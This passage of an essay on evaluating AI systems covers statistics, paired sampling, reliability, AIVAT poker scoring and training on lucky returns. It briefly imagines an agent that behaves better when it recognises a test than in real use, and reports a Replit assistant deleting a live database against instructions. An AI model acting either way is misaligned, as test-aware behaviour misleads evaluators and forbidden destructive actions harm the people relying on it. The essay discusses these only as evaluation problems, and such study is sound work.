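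The paper gives good evidence that the models it tested differ in how they fail as well as in how often, but it doesn't show that advanced systems will lack stable goals.

The distinction between bias and variance matters for repairing a system, because averaging answers reduces only the variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. For example, if bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.05. A harness that did this would make an agent less erratic without changing its weights. But Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for agents whose actions can't be undone.

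### Luck in training

A learned system also has a version of constitutive luck, because its weights depend on factors it didn't control. Its developer chose the training data, and a random seed (a number that determines a program's random choices) may have set the initial weights and the order of the examples.

Statisticians usually calculate bias and variance by training a model repeatedly with different seeds or data, while Hägele and colleagues ran the same trained models repeatedly. Both kinds of variation can affect a single result. Suppose a developer trains ten models by the same method with different seeds. Five of them succeed at a task 80% of the time and the other five 60%. If we pick a model at random and run it once, the variance of the result is

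0.21 = 0.20 + 0.01,

where 0.20 is the average variance between runs of the same model and 0.01 is the variance between the models' success rates. The seed therefore explains less than 5% of the variation in single results. But the luck of the draw tends to even out over many runs, and the luck of the seed doesn't. In 1,000 attempts, one of the better models will succeed about 800 times and one of the worse ones about 600 times.

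The same seed can be a different kind of luck for the developer than for the model. When we evaluate the developer's training method, a bad seed is resultant luck, because the same method could have produced one of the better models. When we evaluate the model, the bad seed is part of what made it the model it is. So the developer can reasonably say that the 60% model understates how good the method is, but the bad seed is no reason to rate the model itself more highly.

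Training can still provide an excuse. Suppose a customer-service model skips identity checks because its training data included thousands of conversations in which employees did the same. If we thought an AI system could deserve blame, this would be a good reason to blame it less, as we might a new employee whose colleagues had taught him bad habits. But the excuse doesn't reduce the money a bank loses by using the model. To decide whether to use it, the bank needs to know how often the model skips the checks, whatever the reason.

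The bank also couldn't subtract the bad luck to find out how good the model is. We can estimate what a runner's time would have been without a strong wind because she would still be the same runner. But if we take away a model's training, only its initial weights are left, and those can't answer a customer. If we imagine better training data instead, we are describing a different model. That may be useful to the developer, but the bank can't use that model because nobody has trained it.

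Evaluators may not remove all of this luck when they try to exclude test problems whose answers were in the training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about problems in SWE-bench Verified, and each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for at least some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

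It is reasonable to exclude bugs whose repairs a model has memorized, because future users will mostly bring bugs whose repairs it has never seen, and its success on the memorized ones is a poor guide to how it will do on those. But excluding them does not correct for luck, since the model can fix the memorized bugs and its memory is as much a part of it as anything else it learned.

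## Comparing AI systems with other things held equal

Before an evaluator can say that one AI system is better than another, she has to make other things equal. She can hold a factor fixed, for example by giving both systems the same amount of memory. Or she can let it vary at random and compare the systems' average results over many runs, so that neither is likely to have much better luck.

### Fixing a factor or averaging over it

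It makes sense to fix a factor that will have one known value when people use the system. For example, a company that has already built its own harness should test every model in that harness. If a factor will keep changing, such as token sampling, server load or the wording of customers' requests, it makes more sense to average over it. To learn how each system will do across all the requests it gets, the company should sample wordings at random from real requests.

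Giving two systems the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompt may suit one of them better. Suppose system A succeeds 80% of the time with one wording of a request and 60% with another, while system B succeeds 70% of the time with either. A would lead by ten points in a test with the first wording and trail by ten in a test with the second. If customers use both wordings equally often, the systems perform equally well. If three quarters of customers use the first, A succeeds 75% of the time and B 70%. An evaluator who tested only the first wording would not discover that A's success rate depends on the wording, even after many runs.

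Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways that kept its meaning, and found that some models were much more sensitive to the wording than others.

A harness can also favour one system. Bjarnason and colleagues tested two coding models, DeepSWE and the larger Devstral-2, in two harnesses. One was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it. The other was nano-agent, which the researchers wrote themselves, so neither model had trained with it. They ran each combination on SWE-Bench-Verified ten times at the temperature the model's developer recommends and ten times at temperature 0.

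| Harness | Temperature | DeepSWE | Devstral-2 | Devstral-2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | Recommended | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.5 points |
| R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2% | 35.4% | 16.2 points |
| nano-agent | Recommended | 31.4% | 63.5% | 32.1 points |
| nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 63.8% | 43.4 points |

An evaluator who used only R2E-Gym at the recommended temperatures would call DeepSWE and Devstral-2 equal. Devstral-2 loses the lead it has in nano-agent mostly because it does far worse in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE's training can explain little of this, since DeepSWE does only three points better in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent.

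Averaging over the two harnesses would give 32.9% and 49.2%, but this isn't very useful, because people run a model in one particular harness. For someone who can choose the harness, it is more useful to compare the models using the harness in which each scores highest, which gives 34.4% and 63.5%.

Testing two models at the same temperature can put one at a disadvantage. The developers recommend a temperature of 1.0 for DeepSWE and 0.2 for Devstral-2. Setting both to 0 lowers DeepSWE's score by 11 points or more and barely changes Devstral-2's. If users will follow the developers' advice, the fairer test runs each model at its own recommended temperature.

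### How many runs a comparison needs

Averaging only works with enough runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators report a standard error beside every score. This is roughly how far a success rate measured in a test typically falls from the system's true rate. For *n* independent runs with success rate *p*, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A system that succeeds in 70 of 100 runs has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Its true rate probably lies within 1.96 standard errors of 70%, or between 61% and 79%. (An interval built this way contains the true rate about 95% of the time.)

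If two systems' runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

SE<sub>A−B</sub> = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²).

If one system scores 70% and another 60%, with 100 runs each, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 6.7 points. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, less than the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. A test at that level has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference between two systems that are equally good.

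The evaluator also wants a good chance of noticing a difference that is real. This chance is the test's power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. In a simple form of Miller's formula, the number of runs per system is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 70% and 60%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 runs per system.

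Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole 500-task benchmark, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. Those 36 runs amount to 18,000 attempts, whereas most published scores come from a single attempt at each task.

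These formulas are unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual error bars understate the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a system succeeds in all ten runs, the first formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system's true success rate were certainly 100%. But a system with a true rate of 75% would also succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

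Some popular benchmarks are small. The mathematics competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 have only 30 and 40 problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest variation on these two sets.

Error bars can also be too narrow when questions are related. The MGSM benchmark, which Miller discusses, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 questions translated into several languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail in German too, so the translations give less information than separate questions would. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error nearly doubled. On a reading benchmark where many questions share a passage, it tripled.

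*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. It also compares two sets of answers from the same model as a check. If an evaluator regularly finds a significant difference between two such sets, her error bars are too narrow.

### More attempts or more tasks

If all 350 runs in the example were attempts at one task, they would show which system is better at that task, but perhaps not at others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* uses a similar design, running each combination it tests 52 times on a single coding task. It measures the quality of what the agent delivers instead of recording a pass or fail.

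Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the benchmark contains these questions and not others that would have served as well. More attempts at each question reduce only the prediction noise. If a model attempts each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

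(variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*.

Suppose, as in one of Miller's examples, that a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. A second attempt at every question reduces the total variance by a third, and four attempts in all reduce it by half. Even unlimited attempts would reduce it by only two thirds, so an evaluator who has already made several attempts per question would do better to find more questions.

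Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its answers no longer vary, but its average scores on the two questions move further apart, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1 and 0. In Miller's own example, lowering the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance from one attempt at each question at the original temperature, so the evaluator has gained no precision and can no longer gain any by repeating questions.

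### Comparing systems task by task

If both systems attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other on each task and average the differences. An easy task then raises both scores and cancels out. The standard error of the average difference is √(Var(*d*)/*n*), where *d* is the difference on one task. When each attempt simply passes or fails,

Var(*d*) = share of tasks on which the results differ − (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)².

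Suppose two agents succeed independently, at rates of 70% and 60% on every task. Their results differ on 46% of tasks, so the variance is 0.46 − 0.01 = 0.45, the same as without pairing. Now suppose half the tasks are easy, with success rates of 95% and 85%, and half are hard, with rates of 45% and 35%. The averages are still 70% and 60%, but the results differ on only 33.5% of tasks. The variance falls to 0.325, and the number of tasks needed falls from 350 to about 255.

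Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For two similar models, pairing therefore roughly halves the number of questions needed. Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, so repeated attempts help more than they do for a single model's score.

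Wang calculates that for typical models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, an observed difference has to be at least 11 points to count as significant when the evaluator compares separate averages. Pairing the models' results by problem reduces this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many attempts per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. For the test to have 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times these values.

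### Giving two models the same luck

Pairing by task cancels differences in task difficulty, so it does not help on a single task or on tasks of equal difficulty. The only variation left in those cases comes from sampling tokens at random, which an evaluator can try to cancel by using the same random numbers for both models.

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the stronger model gives the right one 70% of the time and the weaker model 60%. The method works as follows:

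1. Take the logarithm of each answer's probability. For the stronger model, this is −0.36 for the right answer and −1.20 for the wrong one. For the weaker model, it is −0.51 and −0.92.
2. Draw one random number for each answer and use the same two numbers for both models. Suppose they are 0.20 for the right answer and 0.80 for the wrong one.
3. Add them. The stronger model's totals are −0.16 for the right answer and −0.40 for the wrong one. The weaker model's are −0.31 and −0.12.
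4. Each model gives the answer with the larger total, so here the stronger model is right and the weaker one is wrong.

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution. To generate one, the software draws *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log *u*). With this distribution, each model still gives each answer with its original probability, so the stronger model is still right 70% of the time and the weaker one 60%.

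Sharing random numbers makes the two models disagree less often. The stronger model fails only when the wrong answer's random number exceeds the right answer's by more than 0.85, and the weaker model fails when the difference is more than 0.41. So whenever the stronger model fails, the weaker one fails too. Both succeed on 60% of draws, both fail on 30%, and only the stronger succeeds on the remaining 10%. With separate random numbers, they would disagree on 46% of draws, and the weaker model would do better on 18% of all draws.

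The variance of the difference falls to 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, and the number of pairs needed falls from about 350 to about 70. The second figure is slightly too low, because only about seven of the 70 pairs would show any difference, which is too few for the usual approximation to be accurate. An exact test would need nearly 80 pairs.

For a question this simple, the evaluator can read the probabilities of the two answers directly from each model, as Miller points out, so there is no need to sample. There is more reason to share random numbers when the model has to write out its reasoning or act in several steps, but sharing them also works less well in those cases.

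Once two models given the same random numbers choose different tokens, each continues from its own text, and a random number that leads one model towards the right answer may not do so for the other. If two models have a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each position, they have a 37% chance of having written the same text after 100 tokens and less than a 1% chance after 500. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in a single run. The models' scores can still agree after their texts diverge, but there is less reason to expect it.

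*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that couples whole responses instead of single tokens. The method first draws a complete response from the original model. If the updated model is at least as likely to produce that response, the method uses it for both models. If the updated model is less likely to produce it, say 3% instead of 4%, the method uses it for both three quarters of the time, and otherwise draws the updated model's response from those the update has made more likely. Each model still produces every response as often as it normally would, but the two produce the same response as often as possible. When the responses match, the evaluator knows the difference in their scores is zero without paying anyone to grade them.

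In tests on several training checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this approach reduced the combined cost of generating and grading answers by 46% to 51% with about the same precision. The researchers made this comparison after completing the runs, and only for small models whose probabilities they could compute, so the savings may be smaller for larger systems.

### What shared randomness saves in practice

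In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested the token-by-token method on three Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and on three compressed versions of the largest. They asked each question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, ten times with different random seeds. With shared rather than separate random numbers, they needed 40% fewer samples to compare the two smallest models on computer science questions with the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and was almost zero for very different ones.

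*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found the same limit in an economic simulation. Using the same seeds for two policies reduces error only when their results tend to rise and fall together, and would increase it if one did well when the other did badly.

To use the method, the evaluator also has to control the sampling or obtain the probability of each token, which companies may not allow for their commercial models. The models must divide text into the same tokens, which is usually true for two versions of one model but often not for models from different companies. So the method is best suited to a developer checking whether a small change has improved its own model.

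### When shared luck changes the ranking

Sharing random numbers doesn't change any model's average score, so its only effect on a ranking by average score is to make it more precise. But some rankings depend on win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. For these, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that shared and separate random numbers can give different rankings even with unlimited samples.

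In their example, three models answer two questions, each with one preferred answer:

| Model | Chance on question 1 | Chance on question 2 | Average | Win rate, separate luck | Win rate, shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

With separate luck, model 3 has the highest win rate and model 1 the lowest. With shared luck, model 1 has the highest win rate and model 2 the lowest, the same order as their average scores.

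The example depends on a win rate that ignores ties and losses. When the models' luck is separate, they often disagree by chance on question 1, which gives all of them extra wins and extra losses. If we subtract each model's losses from its wins, the extra ones cancel, and both methods give the same order. Counting a tie as half a win has the same effect.

One experiment used 500 questions from real users, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the models generated answers with separate randomness, the full 8-billion-parameter model won 38.6% of its comparisons and a lightly compressed version won 38.3%. These rates were too close to tell apart, so both models ranked first. When the models used the same randomness, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the full model alone ranked first. Using the same randomness also produced 24% more ties between these two models, as we would expect if they often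 gave nearly the same answer.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing tests may come from the randomness of sampling rather than the model. This is right for win rates that ignore ties. But they also claim that sharing random numbers ensures, loosely speaking, that "no LLM will have better luck than others." This assumes that there is one correct way for two models to have the same luck.

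### Different ways to share luck

In the example with two answers, a simpler method would be to draw one number *u* between 0 and 1 for both models, and say that the stronger model succeeds if *u* is below 0.7 and the weaker if it is below 0.6. They would again disagree on 10% of draws. If the weaker model instead succeeded when *u* was above 0.4, it would still succeed 60% of the time and both models would still receive the same number, but they would disagree on 70% of draws, and it would take about 540 pairs to tell them apart.

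If two models succeed on 70% and 60% of draws, they could disagree on anywhere from 10% to 70% of them. If *s* is the share of draws on which both succeed, they disagree on 1.3 − 2*s*, and *s* can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) gives the general formula for this range. Testing each model separately can't show which rate of disagreement is correct, because every rate in the range fits the same two success rates.

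*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible results. The first action leads to results 1 to 4 with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the second with probabilities of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Someone takes the first action and gets result 2. What result would they have gotten from the second action with the same luck?

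Suppose we lay the possible results of each action along a line from 0 to 1, give each result a length equal to its probability, and pick a point at random. If the first action led to result 2, the point fell between 0.25 and 0.5. If we lay out the results in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 for both actions, a point in that range gives result 3 for the second action. If we use the order 1, 2, 4, 3 for both, it gives result 4. Both orders fit all the probabilities, so we couldn't determine from any amount of data which result the second action would have had.

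Result 3 seems a strange answer because the second action makes it less likely and leaves result 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules out such answers. Roughly, a different result could have occurred only if the change of action made it more likely relative to the result that did occur. The method with Gumbel's random numbers satisfies this condition. When there are only two possible answers, the condition gives the smallest possible disagreement, which is 10% in the example.

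This is a good reason to prefer some ways of sharing luck, but it doesn't make them true. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that Gumbel's method is the only possible one if we also assume that the model chooses a token by adding independent noise to each token's score, but the probabilities don't require that assumption. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Johnson, Maddison and colleagues (2021) argue that we should instead choose whichever method gives the most precise estimates for our purpose. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the method with a line also kept a model's altered outputs closer to its original ones than fresh random numbers did.

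An evaluator can find out what the weaker model would have produced from the stronger model's seed by running it with that seed. But a programmer could rewrite the sampler so that the same seed gave different tokens, without changing how often the model produces any answer. What the weaker model "would have produced with the same luck" therefore depends partly on the sampler rather than the model.

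The way evaluators pair the luck of two identical systems can make one seem better than the other. Suppose each system produces answers worth 1, 2 or 3 points, equally often. If we pair their luck so that when the first gets 1, 2 or 3, the second gets 2, 3 or 1 respectively, the second wins two thirds of the comparisons, although both average 2 points. So evaluators can use shared luck to estimate a difference in average scores with fewer runs, but a single pair of runs doesn't show what one system would have done in the other's place.

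### Reliability over repeated runs

Repeated runs also show how reliable a system is, which its average score doesn't. To measure reliability, an evaluator must let randomness vary between runs, because an agent that repeated the same run every time would look perfectly reliable.

A common measure is pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, pass^*k* is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Over five attempts, this is about 17% for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and 8% for one that succeeds 60% of the time, so the difference between them matters more to a customer who needs five successes in a row than their average scores suggest.

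Real agents are more consistent than this because some tasks are easy for them. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 0.5% of them on all five attempts and 88% at least once. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 15.5% on all five attempts and 52.9% at least once. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 49.1% of tasks on all five attempts and 76.2% at least once.

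A low pass^*k* doesn't show whether an agent is erratic or always wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning, therefore also reports how often a system gives the same verdict on every attempt, correct or not. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. It then compares two settings by the change in the number of successes on each task, so it can detect an improvement from two successes to four even if the agent still fails sometimes.

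In a broader study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times. They also tested how models coped with faulty tools and reworded instructions, and whether a model's confidence matched its success. Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general research tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

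Users may still see far fewer failures than before. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, and their measure of consistent results is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task scores 0.64 both times, yet its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from almost nothing to 59%. The study also used only 26 customer-service tasks and one harness per benchmark, so another harness might give different results.

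Reliability matters more when no one checks an agent's work. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews everything it does but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Comparisons that cannot be made equal

Some differences remain no matter how many tests an evaluator runs. Suppose one customer-service agent checks callers' identities 98% of the time, both in tests and in real use. Another checks 99% of the time in tests but only 80% in real use, because it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second agent scores higher in tests, so more runs only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. Using the same random numbers to test both agents doesn't fix this either.

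The company could instead assign real callers to the two agents at random and audit the logs. This makes the two groups of callers equal on average and removes the difference between test and use, unless the agents can tell that someone will audit them. But the worse agent's mistakes would then affect real customers.

Agents are also hard to compare when their earlier work changes their later tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026) gives a coding agent ten requests in a row for the same web application, and the code and conversation carry over from each request to the next. Two agents start with the same application, but by the fifth request they are working on different code. If one fails, it may have handled that request worse, or its earlier work may have made the request harder.

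The evaluator could give both agents the same code before each request. This would make the fifth request a fair comparison, but an agent that writes messy code would never have to work with that code, which is part of what a long test should measure. It is usually better to equalize only the starting point and compare the whole sequences. The ten results in a sequence are then related, like results on translations of one question. *EvoWeb* has 32 applications, so an evaluator who treated all 320 requests as independent would make the error bars too small. Its report warns that three runs per model are too few to rank models whose scores differ by about 0.01.

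Holding other things equal is hardest for one-off events. Oberst and Sontag begin with a patient who dies in hospital. We may ask whether different treatment would have saved him, but nobody can go back and try it. Wang makes a similar point about experiments outside computing, where people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment and try again.

One-off events can be a problem for comparing AI systems too, because a language model can start again with no memory of its last attempt, but what it acted on often can't be restored. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If the company had saved a complete copy of the database, the instructions and the conversation, an evaluator could run the same model on the copy 1,000 times and count the deletions. She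 could then test another model the same way to learn which is more likely to delete a database in that situation. She still couldn't learn whether the other model would have deleted the original database on that day, because the answer depends on how we match the random draws in one model's run to those in the other's.

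## Separating skill from luck in a single result

We can sometimes work out how much of a result came from the agent's choices and how much from luck, even when the event can't be repeated. To do this, we need to know how good the agent's situation and options were on average.

### Value, advantage and luck

Researchers in reinforcement learning assume that at each step of a run the agent is in some state, takes an action, and may receive a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result is. The return, *G*, is the total of all the rewards in the run. (Researchers often give later rewards less weight, but the argument is simpler without this.) For a given policy, they define three averages:

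- The state value *V*(*s*) is the average return from state *s* onwards if the agent follows the policy.
- The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the policy after that.
- The advantage is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), which is how much higher the expected return is after this action than under the policy's average choice in that state.

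Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′. Before the step it could expect *V*(*s*). Now it has *r* and can expect *V*(*s*′) more. We can split the change into two parts:

*r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) = [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)] + [*r* + *V*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The first bracket is the advantage. The second is luck, which is how much better or worse the result was than the average result after this action.

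If we add up this equation over all the steps of a run, the value of every state in the middle appears on the left once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The value of the final state is zero because no rewards are left. Only the rewards and the starting value *V*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remain, which gives

*G* = *V*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) + sum of the advantages + sum of the luck terms.

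Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive a version of this equation by imagining nature as a second agent that chooses what happens after each action. They call the first agent's advantages "skill", and the luck terms are nature's advantages. Luck averages zero after any action because *Q* is already an average over everything that can follow.

Suppose an agent can take a sure 60 points or a gamble with a 70% chance of 100 points and a 30% chance of nothing. The gamble averages 70 points, so an agent that picks each option half the time has an expected score of 65 before it chooses.

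| What happens | Return | Starting value | Advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the sure 60 | 60 | 65 | −5 | 0 |
| It gambles and wins | 100 | 65 | +5 | +30 |
| It gambles and loses | 0 | 65 | +5 | −70 |

When the agent gambles and loses, its score is 0 = 65 + 5 − 70. The gamble was still the better action despite the worse result, assuming that points measure what matters. For someone who needs 60 points to get home, the sure 60 could be the better choice.

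The action value, *Q*, also makes more precise the earlier suggestion that an agent's product should include how likely the agent made each result but not which result occurred. *Q* depends only on those probabilities and on how good the results are, and the luck terms contain the rest.

### Better than which policy?

An advantage is measured relative to a reference policy. The gamble has an advantage of +5 over a policy that picks each option half the time, +10 over one that always takes the sure 60, and zero over one that always gambles. If we measure an agent against its own policy, its advantages average zero no matter how good or bad the agent is.

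To compare agents, an evaluator therefore needs one reference policy for all of them. The equation allows this because it holds for any agent's run, whether or not the agent follows the reference policy. Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that an agent's total advantage, averaged over many runs, equals its average return minus the reference policy's. In the example, an agent that always gambles gets +5 and one that always takes the sure 60 gets −5, and the gap of 10 is the true difference between their average returns.

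Regret is the expected return of the best available action minus that of the action taken, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Gambling has a regret of 0 and taking the sure 60 has a regret of 10, whatever the agent usually does. If we add a third option worth a sure 90, which the reference policy never picks, gambling keeps its advantage of +5 but now has a regret of 20. So an action can be better than the policy's average choice and still be a poor one. We should therefore use regret to check whether an action could have been better, as P1 requires.

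When an action has later steps, advantage and regret can also rank the options differently. Suppose that a prompt review from Professor Procrastinate is worth 100, a late review is worth nothing, declining is worth 50, and he would finish on time only 10% of the time. Given his own policy, accepting is worth 10, so declining has the higher advantage, as an actualist would expect. Regret is calculated as if he would write the review on time, so accepting is worth 100 and declining has a regret of 50, as a possibilist would expect. An evaluator who picks one measure therefore takes a side in the dispute between actualists and possibilists, which the mathematics doesn't settle.

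### Taking the luck out of poker

In 2015, a poker program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is a compulsory bet that players also use as a unit.) Professionals consider that margin huge, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance because the luck of the cards affects results so much.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, developed a method for removing much of this luck. For each random event in a hand, such as the dealing of a card, AIVAT adds a correction to the result:

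correction = average estimated value over everything that could have happened − estimated value after what did happen.

Correcting for luck lowers the player's score after a good card and raises it after a bad one. The corrections average zero, so they don't change the player's average score, even if the value estimates are poor.

Suppose an evaluator wrongly thinks that winning the 70% gamble is worth 80 and losing it is worth 20. Her estimates average 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. A win then scores 100 + 62 − 80 = 82, and a loss scores 0 + 62 − 20 = 42. The corrected scores still average 0.7 × 82 + 0.3 × 42 = 70, but they are 40 points apart instead of 100. With the right estimates, a win and a loss would both score exactly 70.

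Good poker players also choose at random, for example by bluffing with some weak hands but not others. If the evaluator knows the probability of each choice, AIVAT corrects for these choices as it does for cards. An agent that tosses a coin between the sure 60 and the gamble would then score 65 every time.

Pan and Schölkopf would instead count the toss as skill, because it determined what the agent did. Both treatments are reasonable for different purposes. An evaluator judging one action should count the toss that produced it, but one judging the agent should average over the possible tosses, since the agent would have had the same policy if the coin had landed the other way. The same applies to a language model that samples an unlikely and harmful token.

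AIVAT's third part uses the fact that players can't see each other's private cards. If a player had held different cards but bet the same way, the opponent would have acted just as before. AIVAT therefore averages over all the cards the player could have held, weighted by how likely her strategy was to bet the same way with them.

The method requires the probabilities of the cards, the action probabilities of at least one player, and an estimate of how good each situation is. It doesn't require the opponent's strategy. In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it reduced the standard deviation of the results from 26.0 chips to 8.1, compared with 16.1 for the best combination of earlier methods. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so an evaluator could reach the same precision with about a tenth of the hands.

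The poker program Pluribus is an example of a good agent with a poor result. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 8.8. With AIVAT, a method that reduces the effect of luck on the estimate, the result was a gain of 4.8 with a standard error of 2.5. The raw loss was weak evidence about Pluribus's skill because the standard error was larger than the loss.

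Kim and Sandholm also show that an evaluator could abuse the method by adjusting the value estimates until she gets the result she wants. Using the same hands, they found, for each of 14 players including Pluribus, estimates that made the player a clear winner and others that made the same player a clear loser, both with overwhelming statistical significance. The corrections average zero only if the estimates don't depend on the hands being scored, so the evaluator must fix the estimates before she sees those hands.

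### Language models at the poker table

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) applied AIVAT to language models in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. Each model played 5,000 hands against the GTO Wizard company's poker program. After the correction for luck, GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands, while the much older GPT-4 lost 136. GPT-4o lost about 65, as did an agent that folded whenever it could. The tests date from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

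A company may not reveal its model's action probabilities, but AIVAT can work without them if the evaluator knows the other player's strategy. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models against the same program, reports that using the program's strategy in this way reduced variance about thirtyfold.

The corrected score still depends on the opponent. Provost and colleagues explain this with rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who picks at random, a player who always chooses rock breaks even, although anyone who noticed the habit would beat her every time. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark can't detect this kind of weakness.

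Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, use the correction to decide when a test can stop. They analysed 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents, which cost 7 to 30 cents each, and found that AIVAT reduced variance by a median factor of 54. With the correction, they needed a median of about 57 hands to estimate an agent's average result to within half a big blind per hand, whereas even the 4,000 to 5,000 available hands were too few without it.

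A precision of half a big blind per hand is coarse. It equals 50 big blinds per 100 hands, which is about the difference between GPT-5.3 and an agent that always folds. Ten times the precision would take roughly 100 times as many hands, or more than 5,000. The intervals were also too narrow. When Li and colleagues resampled the corrected results, the procedure gave false positives about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

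### Learning from lucky results

A training method that ignores luck can teach an agent to copy bad decisions. Suppose an agent can take a sure 60 or a gamble that has a 50% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble is worth 50 on average, so the sure 60 is better. A developer records many runs and trains a model to predict the agent's action from the return that followed. She then uses the model to choose actions by giving it a target return of 100. Every recorded run that earned 100 was a winning gamble, so the model will always gamble and will average 50.

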